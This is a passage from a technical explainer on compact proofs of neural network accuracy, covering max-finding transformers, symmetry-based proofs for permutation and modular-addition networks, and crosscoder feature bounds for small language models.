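The networks for twenty numbers have a true accuracy of about 99.5%, estimated from samples, so the gap between the bound and the true accuracy has grown to 11 points. One likely reason is that a single failed t′ rules out every input that contains it, and long inputs contain more numbers. The pure sequences also become less realistic, because the proof may have to consider a sequence with eighteen 62s to cover an input that contains one.

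The cubic proof grows much faster with vocabulary size than with input length. For inputs of ten numbers, doubling the possible values from 64 to 128 multiplied the operations by eight, from 2²⁸ to 2³¹. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The cube of that number alone would be about 10¹⁴, and the cubic proof is for a network with only one attention head.

### Merging all the small numbers

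To use fewer than a cubic number of cases, a proof can't check every t′ for every pair of m and q. Gross and colleagues therefore merge all values of t′ that are at least some chosen gap g below m. For each combination of m, q and the number of tokens below m, one case covers all inputs whose smaller numbers are at most m − g. This leaves about 6,300 cases for inputs of four numbers.

Merging works because attention falls off quickly for numbers further below the maximum. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, full attention to a smaller number could typically favour some wrong answer by up to about 43, while the largest number usually favours itself by at least 7. A number one below the maximum gets less than a third of the maximum's weight, which reduces its effect to about 13, still enough to change the answer. The effect is about 1.1 for a number three below the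 maximum and about 0.3 for a number four below. That far down, it hardly matters which number it is, so the proof can assume the worst one.

The proof also chooses the worst score and the worst OV entries separately. For example, it may combine the score of token 46 with the OV entries of token 3, as if a single token had both. Finding the worst real token would take a separate calculation for each combination of m, q and t′, which the proof has to avoid.

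A smaller gap covers more inputs but makes the worst case harder to rule out. The proof counts inputs with a number inside the gap as wrong. If every case needed a gap of 2, that would be about 6% of all inputs, and with a gap of 5 it would be about 23%. In practice, most gaps are between 1 and 5. Gross and colleagues find the gaps with a search that, in its simplest form, takes longer than brute force. The proof itself contains only a table of gaps and the check that each one works.

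All these proofs treat each of the 64 possible largest numbers separately. Gross told Filan that this is partly because of how the network represents its input. The network receives 40 and 41 as unrelated symbols, so we don't know in advance how its treatment of one relates to its treatment of the other.

### Bounding parts separately without losing too much

Other calculations also run over three variables, so merging the small numbers isn't enough. For example, for each m and q, the proof has to add the OV circuit's contribution for m to the direct path's contribution for q and compare the totals for all 64 answers. It can save time by first finding the worst direct-path contribution over all query tokens, then adding it once for each m. But separate worst cases can be impossible to combine, as with the ranges of x and −x in interval propagation.

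The "mean+diff" trick removes much of this error. Let y be 0 or 1, let z be −1 or +1, and let

f = 10y, g = 10(1 − y) + z.

The sum f + g is always 10 + z, so its true minimum is 9. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 for f, at y = 0, and −1 for g, at y = 1 and z = −1. Adding these gives a lower bound of −1, which is below the true minimum because the two minima use different values of y.

The trick splits g into its average over z, which is 10(1 − y), and the remainder, which is z. Adding the average to f before minimising gives 10y + 10(1 − y) = 10 for both values of y. The minimum of z is −1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9, which is exact.

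In general, f may depend on x and y, and g on y and z. The trick uses the inequality

min (f + g) ≥ min (f + mean of g over z) + min (g − mean of g over z).

Each minimum on the right involves only two variables, so the computation grows with the square of the number of values rather than the cube. The inequality always holds, but the bound is good only if g changes little with z. If g changes a lot, the bound can be worse than the one from minimising f and g separately.

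Knowing how the network works helps in choosing which variable to average over. The query token has little influence on the scores or the direct path, so the proof averages over it and bounds the small differences by their worst values. This raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

| Proof | Running time grows with | Operations | Average bound, 4 numbers | Average bound, 20 numbers |
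|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 99.5% (estimate) |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 48.6% |

Here v is the number of possible tokens, k the length of the input and d the width of the network, which is 32.

For four numbers, the sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but its bound is 25 points lower. The shorter proof isn't worth the weaker bound at a vocabulary of 64, where the cubic proof already takes very little time. Removing a factor of v would matter far more with a vocabulary of 50,000. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Some of these save further work by approximating the tables, but they generally gave even weaker bounds.

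### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues argue that compact proofs both require and provide an understanding of the network. To test this, they measure how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. A proof treats some parts of the computation as black boxes, looking up their outputs without using an explanation of how they arise. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of values needed to specify all the black boxes. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers adds 128.

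The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box with 2²⁴ inputs and 64 logits per input, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs the three 64 × 64 tables, plus two 4 × 64 tables for the effects of position. Together these have 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴. The figure for the sub-cubic proof is about 2¹³. Gross and colleagues found that, across all their strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter.

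This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a proof usually has to process the values in its black boxes, so one with fewer such values will tend to be shorter almost by definition. The relationship also isn't strict. One group of strategies leaves only 2¹² unexplained dimensions but takes 2²² operations, twice as many as the sub-cubic proof in the table.

A comparison between networks avoids this problem because it keeps the proof the same. Some strategies assume that the score depends only on the size of the number and not on the query token. (More precisely, they treat the QK table as having rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.) This assumption is nearly true of every network, but more so for some than for others. Gross and colleagues found that the bound was tighter for networks that fit the assumption better. For the strategy with the clearest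 trend, this explained about 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. So a more accurate interpretation leads to a better bound at the same proof length, at least for this part of this network.

Across all the strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are mostly the very short ones, and a very short proof has to discard more detail. Understanding recovers only some of the accuracy lost this way.

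Difficulty in shortening a proof can also reveal what nobody understands yet. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices, and they suspect the reason is that they don't know how the weights do the copying. By contrast, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row barely changed the bound, which shows that the direct path hardly depends on the query token. They concede, however, that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the network. Most of what the proofs used was already visible in plots of the tables.

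### Beyond finding a maximum

Gross and colleagues chose the task because it was the simplest one on which they could ask whether any proof can beat brute force. The convexity argument should apply to other tasks in which a network has to retrieve one element of its input. It requires the network to have only one softmax, so that the logits are a weighted average plus a term that depends only on the query token. A second layer breaks this form because it averages vectors that are already mixtures of several tokens.

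One open problem that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) list in *Compact Proofs*, the slides of a talk, is that proof length may grow exponentially with the number of layers. They suggest induction heads as a test case. These are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and they normally rely on a head in a previous layer. They also propose using AI to find interpretations and to write proofs that software can check.

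In later projects, Gross and co-authors wrote proofs for networks that do modular addition and group operations. These networks contain ReLU neurons, and the proofs need an argument from symmetry. Gross told Filan that he had feared the methods for bounding matrix products were specific to finding a maximum, but they worked unchanged in both projects. He then began working on learned features in small language models, which led to the bounds for single layers published in 2026.

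Researchers disagree about whether any of this can scale to large networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the original project, responded to it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, and values the proofs mainly as a starting point for alternatives. With its response, ARC published a draft by Gabriel Wu that applies one such alternative, a heuristic explanation, to the same maximum-finding network. A heuristic explanation aims to estimate the network's behaviour well, without a worst-case guarantee. Gross was more optimistic in 2025, and told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. But he expected that the networks might have to change, for example through extra training that suppresses small weights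 with no apparent function.

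## Using symmetry to check one case for many

The proofs about the maximum-finding transformer need separate cases for 40 and 41, because nothing guarantees that the network handles them alike. For some other networks, we know exactly how a certain change to the input changes the output. Checking one input is then enough to cover every input we can reach from it by such changes.

The network x + 0.99·ReLU(y − x) approximates the maximum of x and y. Adding the same number t to both inputs doesn't change y − x, so the output rises by t. The true maximum also rises by t, so the error stays the same. The error therefore depends only on y − x, which has 127 possible values from −63 to 63, so 127 checks replace 4,096.

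*A Hoare Logic for Symmetry Properties* (2025) formalizes this kind of argument for computer programs. One of its examples is a simple model of a car with a position (x, y). The proof first shows that the program behaves the same way from every starting position, apart from a shift. It then has to check the property of interest only for a car that starts at (0, 0). For a trained network, proving the symmetry is most of the work, though mathematicians often skip this step with the words "without loss of generality".

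### Groups, cosets and equivariance

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. It has one element, called e, that changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group of 12 elements under addition, where 9 + 5 = 2. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects, called permutations, form a group called S₅, where the product xy means "apply y, then x".

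On the clock, the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a smaller group, or subgroup, because adding any two of them gives one of the four. Shifting them by one hour gives 1, 4, 7 and 10, and shifting them by two gives 2, 5, 8 and 11. These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup, and every hour belongs to exactly one of them. If a function has the same value throughout each coset, three evaluations, one in each coset, determine it for all 12 hours. In S₅, the 24 permutations that leave the first object in place form a subgroup. Its cosets are five sets of 24 that together contain all 120 permutations, and the permutations in each set all send the first object to the same place.

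A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. Adding t to both inputs of the maximum network adds t to its output and leaves its error unchanged, so the output is equivariant and the error is invariant.

### A network that multiplies permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 networks to multiply elements of S₅. A network receives two permutations x and y and computes a logit for each of the 120 possible answers z. It is right if xy has the largest logit. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 input pairs. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and its logits are

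f(z | x, y) = β(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z)·ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

Here lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ are learned tables for neuron i, with one number for each permutation, and β is a learned bias.

In many of the trained networks, these tables follow a pattern. Wu and colleagues describe it using sets of vectors that the permutations rearrange, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. For those five vectors, five numbers a₁, …, a₅, one for each object, determine the pattern. Each pair (i, j) has its own neuron, for a total of 25. Neuron (i, j) takes the number for the object that x sends to position i, subtracts the number for the position that y sends j to, and applies ReLU. The result lowers the logit of every z that sends j to i.

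Adding up the 25 neurons gives each answer z a penalty. Apart from a constant that is the same for all answers, the logit of z is minus

Σₖ ReLU(a_w(k) − aₖ), where w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

If z = xy, then w leaves every object in place, so every term is zero. For any other z, w moves some objects. If the five numbers are all different, at least one object moves to a position with a larger number, so the penalty is positive and z scores lower than the right answer, xy.

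The same construction works for three objects, which have six permutations and 36 input pairs. Let the numbers be 0, 1 and 3. The penalty is 0 if w moves nothing, 1 if it swaps the first two objects, 2 if it swaps the last two, and 3 for each of the other three permutations. For each of the 36 pairs, the six answers get the penalties 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 in some order, and the right answer always gets 0, so the margin is always 1.

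For S₅ the reasoning is the same. The penalty depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so

f(z | x, y) = f(x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | e, e).

Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, because it is a symmetry in each of the two inputs. As z runs through all 120 permutations, so does x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The logits for any pair (x, y) are therefore the logits for (e, e) in a different order, and the right answer, xy, always gets the logit that e gets for (e, e). All 14,400 pairs have the same margin, so running the network on one pair is enough to find it.

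Trained networks usually contain several such circuits built on different sets of vectors. The pattern also explains the older puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another. The common one needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

### Four steps to an accuracy bound

A trained network only approximately follows the pattern, so its margins differ from pair to pair. The proof therefore compares the network with an idealised model that follows the pattern exactly. The verifier program receives the network's weights and an explanation, which assigns each neuron to a circuit and a pair of vectors. It then works in four steps.

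1. Build the idealised model from the explanation, after checking that the vectors and numbers have the structure the symmetry argument needs.
2. Run the idealised model on a single pair to find its margin M.
3. For each pair (x, y), compute a limit L(x, y) on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. It covers the largest difference for any wrong answer plus the amount by which the right answer's logit may be lower.
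4. Count the pairs for which M is larger than L(x, y). Their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

Suppose the idealised margin is 10. If the wrong answers' logits are at most 4 higher in the real network than in the idealised model, and the right answer's is at most 3 lower, the right answer still leads by at least 3. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised model is far from the real one and few pairs pass.

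Gross told Filan that such a proof explains both how the idealised weights compute the right answer and how this particular network comes to be close to the idealised one. The first explanation took mathematical insight into the group, and the second took a lot of tedious work bounding matrix products.

### One case for the margin, 14,400 for the distance

On average, the verifier took 0.75 seconds per network and brute force took 2.20 seconds. A threefold gain seems small when symmetry has replaced 14,400 margins with one. The reason is in the costs of the steps, where m is the number of neurons and |G| the number of group elements:

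| Computation | Cost grows with | Value for S₅ and 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | m·\|G\|³ | 221 million |
| Margin of the idealised model | m·\|G\| | 15,000 |
| Distance to the real network | m·\|G\|² | 1.8 million |

The distance step still goes through every pair, because the real network isn't exactly symmetric and its small deviations can differ from pair to pair. For each pair, it measures how much the hidden layer differs between the two networks and multiplies that by a bound on how much the output weights can amplify it. This is faster than brute force only because it doesn't compute 120 logits for each pair.

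These time estimates would allow a speedup of up to about 120 times, but they leave out constant factors. The distance step has to compute the hidden layers of both networks, and checking the explanation can also take time proportional to m·|G|². Brute force consists mainly of large matrix products, which computers do very efficiently, so the actual speedup is probably smaller still. It should grow in proportion to the size of the group.

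The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound was 50.4%, because most bounds were close to 100% or exactly 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not follow the pattern. Without the 45 networks that did not, the average bound was 91.7%.

The deviating networks were still accurate. In some, the numbers a₁, …, a₅ differ from neuron to neuron, so rearranging the objects can change the sum. These networks also tend to have larger weights and a worse training loss, as if training had got stuck in a poor solution. Other networks lack the neurons for some pairs (i, j). In both cases, the proof of symmetry fails, and the verifier has no other way to find a margin for all pairs at once.

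The method also gave useful bounds for some networks trained on two smaller groups. On S₄, which has 24 elements, 48% of the networks deviated from the pattern, and on A₅, which has 60, 78% did. Missing neurons are more common in networks trained on groups that need many vectors relative to their size.

### Why cosets alone gave no bound

In the pattern above, the object that x sends to position i determines the part of neuron (i, j) that depends on x. That part therefore takes only five values, each shared by 24 permutations that form a coset. Dashiell Stander and colleagues noticed this earlier in 2024 and proposed that the networks compute products using cosets. Their explanation seems ideal for a short proof, since each table could be checked using just one permutation per coset.

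Symmetry determines only which entries of a table are equal, not the five values or how they should be related from one neuron to another. The two numbers entering a neuron must also cancel when the product xy belongs to a certain coset, and the neuron must favour answers outside that coset. Many tables meet these requirements, including some in which the numbers also nearly cancel for other products, which makes the neuron of little use.

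When Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a verifier, they had to assume the worst case for everything it did not specify. The idealised models still had positive margins, but the upper bounds on their distance from the real networks were larger. The resulting lower bound on accuracy was 0% in every experiment, even for a network whose accuracy they proved to be 100% with the full explanation.

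Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the coset explanation, because some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. But they also found that the usual tests of such explanations can be too lenient. Stander and colleagues had altered their network in several ways, for instance by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, and the effects fitted the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53, and the effects went in the same direction, even though the coset explanation can't apply there because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are itself and {0}.

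### Addition as the area under a curve

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that had learned addition modulo 59, which works like addition on a clock with 59 hours. The attention weights are fixed, so the only nonlinear part is a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The networks are correct on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the ReLU layer, but had established this only by running the layer on every input.

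The network places numbers on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number n sits at the angle Aₙ = 2πkn/59. Adding numbers adds their angles, and going once round the circle corresponds to starting again at 0. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and nearly every neuron works mainly with one of them.

A neuron also has a phase φ, which is an angle of its own. When the inputs are a and b, it receives, apart from a scaling factor,

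cos(A_a + φ) + cos(A_b + φ) = 2·cos((A_a − A_b)/2)·cos(s + φ), where s = (A_a + A_b)/2.

The factor cos((A_a − A_b)/2) is the same for all neurons with the same frequency, so we can set it aside for now. Yip and colleagues discovered that a neuron's effect on the logit of an answer c is proportional to cos(A_c + 2φ), with a phase twice as large as on the input side. Neuron i therefore contributes

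wᵢ·ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ))·cos(A_c + 2φᵢ).

This is the area of a rectangle with width wᵢ, whose height is the value of a curve at φᵢ. Together, the rectangles approximate the area under the curve all the way round the circle:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(A_c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(A_a + A_b − A_c), with φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is largest when c is a + b modulo 59, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

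The identity follows from a symmetry. Substitute u = s + φ. This shifts the curve along the circle, but the curve repeats after a full turn, so the area doesn't change. With D = A_a + A_b − A_c, the second factor becomes

cos(2u − D) = cos(D)·cos(2u) + sin(D)·sin(2u).

The sin(2u) term integrates to zero because its values at u and −u cancel. The integral of cos(u)·cos(2u) from −π/2 to π/2 is 2/3, so the remaining term is (2/3)·cos(D).

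The inputs and the answer now appear only in cos(D), outside the integral. Gross told Filan that the argument hardly depends on the choice of ReLU, since the remaining integral only has to be positive for the right answer to score highest. He said the same symmetry underlies the group proofs and inspired them.

### One error bound for every input

The network has finitely many neurons, so its rectangles only approximate the area. Yip and colleagues bound the error without running the network on any input. They first split ReLU(t) into t/2 + |t|/2. The half without the absolute value contributes nothing to the integral and, being linear, is easy to handle separately. This leaves the curve

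h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)|·cos(A_c + 2φ),

apart from a factor of ½. Its slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance d from φᵢ, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. If the rectangle extends from p to q, with φᵢ in between, its error is at most

2·∫ |φ − φᵢ| dφ = (q − φᵢ)² + (φᵢ − p)², with φ from p to q.

Adding this up over all neurons with the same frequency gives a bound on the total error. The bound depends only on the neurons' phases and widths, so it is the same for all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of two inputs and an answer. A second term accounts for output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases. The calculation takes time linear in the number of parameters.

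Yip and colleagues judge the result by dividing the error by the average size of the true area. A relative error of 1 would be no better than guessing that the area is zero.

| Frequency | True relative error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are useful but about 11 to 16 times as large as the true errors. In the real network, rectangles that are too high partly offset others that are too low, while the bound adds up all the errors as if they had the same sign. The uneven placement of the rectangles also matters. If the roughly 116 neurons with frequency 12 were evenly spaced, with each phase in the middle of its rectangle, the formula above would give a relative error of about 0.2. Gross told Filan that the looseness of the bounds reflects a gap in understanding. The researchers know which points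 on the curve the network uses, but not why these points give such a good approximation.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points to check whether the result depended on the choice of network. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. These 100 networks gave 358 pairs of network and frequency, and the true errors were all below 0.1 in 295 of the pairs (82%). For those 295 pairs, the median bound was 47% of the vacuous value. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of their networks with missing neurons also approximate a sum in this way.

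The bound covers only the numerical integration, not the accuracy of the whole network. It leaves out several smaller terms, such as the biases and the connections that bypass the ReLU layer. A relative error of 0.5 would also be much too large to separate the right answer from wrong ones. At frequency 12, an answer that is off by 5 gets 99.4% of the right answer's score, because 5 × 12 = 60 is only one step past a full turn. The network uses its other frequencies to distinguish the two.

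An accuracy proof would also have to deal with the size of the factor cos((A_a − A_b)/2), though not its sign. When a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, the factor is close to zero and all the scores at that frequency shrink together. The idealised margin therefore depends on the difference between a and b, whereas for S₅ it was the same for every pair. This would give 30 cases instead of one. The real network partly compensates because most neurons also respond slightly to twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's logit when the factor is small. A complete idealised model would have to include this effect.

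### Synonyms and capital letters

Filan pointed out that group multiplication is bound to be symmetric, since groups are the mathematics of symmetry, but that language modelling doesn't look symmetric at all. Gross replied that the symmetry in these proofs depends on two things he would also expect in language. Some differences between inputs don't matter, and they are irrelevant in the same way across many inputs. Synonyms are one example. A simpler one is a word with and without a capital letter, which a model should treat the same in almost all cases. A proof could then treat two data points that differ only in this way as one case.

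He guessed that this kind of merging would keep the bound useful, but that most of the more complicated explanations researchers have found so far would make it useless. He had not looked closely at whether the largest models behave this way.

A capitalised word often consists of different tokens from the same word in lower case, so a model has to learn that the two are related. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of benchmark questions. This changed how much attention the altered words received in all seven of the tested language models that answer without reasoning first. Alternating capitals, as in "wRoNg", lowered accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Putting only the answer in capitals often raised it.

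These are much larger changes than Gross had in mind. In the model that Dillitzer and colleagues examined first, capitalising just the first letter of each word in the answer typically changed attention by less than 0.4 percentage points. In models that reason before answering, even the extreme changes usually changed accuracy by less than half a point, though individual answers can change while the average stays the same.

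Rewording a question is a harder test. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several versions of the same factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But depending on the model and benchmark, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the rewordings for up to 23% of questions. Up to 47% of the sets of rewordings got conflicting answers. Human checkers confirmed 92% to 98% of the rewordings as equivalent, though some of the conflicts may come from rewordings that changed the meaning.

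Faghih and colleagues also measure how often a model is right on every version of a question. This is the highest accuracy a proof could establish if it treated all versions of a question as one case, since a single wrong answer prevents the proof from counting any version in that case as correct. A proof can establish a higher accuracy by splitting the cases in which the answers conflict, but then it needs more cases and a way to tell which ones to split.

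In *FormInv* (2026), nine models judged reworded mathematical theorems, and their consistency ranged from 54.4% to 83.5%. Repeating the same wording produced almost no variation, so the inconsistency came from the rewording. Most of the models had to answer in at most 20 tokens, which left them no room to reason. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found more stability in open-ended writing. Across 42 models, answers to reworded prompts had an average similarity of 0.781, compared with 0.821 for repeated answers to the same prompt. Even when answers are similar, a proof about accuracy must show that the differences between them never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

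*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) points out that even the strongest models can still fail at tasks people consider simple. It introduces a benchmark of elementary tasks that measures whether a model solves them consistently, both across repeated runs and across closely related variants. This consistency score is closer than ordinary accuracy to what a proof with merged cases would need.

These tests suggest that simple symmetries hold for most inputs, with exceptions that are hard to predict. For S₅, Wu and colleagues derived the idealised model's symmetry from the structure of its weights, then bounded how far the real network deviates from it. By contrast, when a language model gives equivalent answers to two wordings of a question, that doesn't bound how much its answer to a third could differ. Training could make the deviations smaller. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models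 to be self-consistent and proposes objectives that reward equivalent answers to equivalent questions. These objectives are meant to make models more reliable, but they might also let a proof merge more inputs into one case.

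## Treating learned features as cases

A person can name some regularities in advance, such as synonyms and capital letters. A language model also responds to thousands of other properties of its input that nobody has listed, so a proof about the model needs an automatic way to find them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this. Gross told Filan that one variety, the crosscoder, yields something very close to a proof almost fully automatically.

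### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

At every layer and token position, a transformer computes a vector of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes such a vector a, turns it into a longer list of strengths u, and tries to rebuild a from the list:

u = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc), a ≈ W_dec·u + b_dec.

Training rewards both accurate reconstruction of the activations and lists in which nearly all strengths are zero. Each entry of the list is a feature. Column v of W_dec is the direction that feature v adds to the activations, and uᵥ is how much of it to add. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

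Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, introduced the crosscoder, which reads several layers at once. It produces a single list u but has a separate decoder for each layer, so each feature has a direction in every layer. The main crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* covers all four layers of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple English stories. It has 1,536 features, of which about 20 are active at a time.

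### One input in twenty cases

A feature used as a case covers the set of inputs on which it is active. The shape of this set depends on the autoencoder. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that a feature of a standard autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest strengths, a feature is active in a wedge where its strength is among those k.

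These cases overlap, so an input with 20 active features lies in 20 cases at once, and none of them determines the output. For example, knowing that a text is in French doesn't tell us how well the model will predict its next word. A feature can still supply one piece of a calculation, much as each input in the parity proof belonged to 19 cases, one for every step. The proof then has to combine these pieces, which is the difficult part.

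| Handled separately | Number for 1,536 features |
|---|---|
| Single features | 1,536 |
| Pairs | 1.2 million |
| Triples | 603 million |
| Combinations of 20 | 1.9 × 10⁴⁵ |

If k of F features are active, there are C(F, k) possible combinations, and the strengths of the active features vary too. A proof about a fixed dataset needs only the combinations that occur in it, but almost every data point may have its own combination. Using a separate case for each combination could then be no better than brute force. Features save work only if a proof can handle them one at a time, or at most in pairs.

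### From a crosscoder to a proof

The proof bounds a model's average loss on a dataset, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Each token position counts as a data point. Here aˡ denotes the true activations after layer l, fˡ the function the layer computes, and Dˡ the crosscoder's decoder at that layer, with its bias set to zero. The verifier program does the following.

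1. Read the feature list u for every data point. The proof contains these lists, but not the work of producing them.
2. Decode u at the last layer, convert the result to logits, and compute the loss. This is the loss the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
3. Decode u at the first layer and measure its distance ε⁰ from the real token embedding.
4. Bound how far the real activations can drift from the decoded ones by the last layer, and add the effect of this drift to the loss.

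The lists don't have to be correct, because a bad one only loosens the bound.

For the last step, suppose the error before layer l is at most εˡ⁻¹. If the layer can magnify differences by at most a factor Kˡ, the triangle inequality gives

εˡ ≤ Kˡ·εˡ⁻¹ + ‖fˡ(Dˡ⁻¹u) − Dˡu‖.

The last term compares what the layer does to the decoded features with what the crosscoder predicts. Computing it directly would mean running the layer on every data point, which is brute force again. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore splits it. Let gᵥ(s) be the layer's typical response to feature v alone at strength s, and let eᵥ be the list with a 1 for feature v and zeros elsewhere. Then

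‖fˡ(Dˡ⁻¹u) − Dˡu‖ ≤ ‖fˡ(Dˡ⁻¹u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + Σ ‖gᵥ(uᵥ) − uᵥDˡeᵥ‖.

Each term of the final sum depends only on the strength of one feature, so the verifier can tabulate the term once per feature and look it up for every data point. The table leaves out the interaction error, which is the difference between the layer's response to all active features together and the sum of its responses to each one separately. The linear interaction assumption is that this error is small.

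Separate autoencoders for each layer would not be enough, because each would have its own features, with no rule for matching them to features in the next layer. There would be nothing to compare gᵥ(uᵥ) with until someone worked out, and proved, how each layer's features produce the next layer's. A crosscoder avoids this problem because feature 591 in layer 1 is also feature 591 in layer 2. However, it does not explain how a layer creates a new feature. If a layer combines "star" and "coffee" into a new feature for the company, that counts as an error in the proof unless someone adds an account of the circuit.

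### Where sums fail

ReLU breaks the linear interaction assumption when features pull a neuron in opposite directions. Suppose two features contribute the following amounts to a neuron's input:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | ReLU of the sum | Sum of the ReLUs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

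The difference is zero if the contributions have the same sign, and otherwise equals the smaller of their absolute values. A bias acts like one more feature that is always active, so two features that each contribute 1 can interact at a neuron with a bias of −1, which switches on only when both are present.

Filan asked why checking pairs should be enough when three or five features might interact in some peculiar way. For ReLU, the difference with any number of features is the total of the positive contributions or the total of the negative ones, whichever is smaller in size. This is never more than the sum of the differences for all the separate pairs. So a verifier could work out the worst interaction for each pair once, then add up the results for the 190 pairs in a data point with 20 active features.

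The bound is valid but can be very loose. If ten features contribute 1 each and ten contribute −1 each, the true difference is 10, but 100 pairs each contribute 1 to the bound.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* instead keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one with the largest contribution. Since the output of ReLU never changes by more than its input, the error is at most the total size of the ignored contributions. In the example with twenty features, this bound is 19. The paper's interaction measure for a dominant feature i and another feature j is j's share of the error. It multiplies the size of j's contribution to the neuron by the size of the neuron's output weights, then divides by the typical size of the activations so that layers can be compared.

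Gross gave Filan a more practical argument for pairs. He said a proof could treat each feature separately, but it would then have to treat every feature as if it were the strongest. With 100 active features, this leaves 99 error terms, each as large as possible. Pairs are the smallest groups that let a proof establish which feature a neuron mainly responds to. Where three features interact, the proof can consider triples, but it will be longer.

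### Attention

Attention also combines features from different positions. To continue "The first letter of January is", a model has to get the J from an earlier word, because nothing at the position of "is" contains it before attention.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* breaks an attention score into parts. It first subtracts the average activations at each position, which accounts for habits such as attending to the previous few tokens. The part specific to the text is then a sum over pairs of features,

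Σ uₖ·uₗ′·cₖₗ,

where u lists the features at the position that is reading, u′ those at the position it reads from, and cₖₗ is a fixed number for features k and l. A verifier can compute these coefficients once, about 2.4 million of them per attention head for 1,536 features.

With 20 features at each position, a score is a sum of 400 products. An ordinary head typically needs only 64 or 128 multiplications per score once it has computed its query and key vectors, so the expansion saves work only if nearly all the products are negligible. The paper plots one example in which a single pair of features far outweighs all the others. That is encouraging but isn't much evidence, and a proof would also have to bound the many small coefficients. The paper doesn't yet have a complete proof for attention, because softmax and the copied vectors still need bounds. It also doesn't deal with layer normalisation,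 which rescales the activations between layers.

### When the proof is shorter than brute force

Let N be the number of data points, P the number of weights in the model, and V the size of the vocabulary. Running the model takes about P multiplications per data point, so brute force takes N·P. For the crosscoder proof there are two main costs:

- Computing the implied loss takes about k·V multiplications per data point, if the verifier first tabulates how much each feature adds to each logit.
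- Gross estimated that bounding the interactions takes about one run of the model for each pair of features, or F²·P in total.

The proof length is therefore roughly

N·k·V + F²·P,

plus whatever it takes to explain the interactions that turn out to be large. The term F²·P is smaller than N·P only if F² is smaller than N.

| Features | Data points needed before F² is smaller |
|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.4 million |
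| 100,000 | 10 billion |
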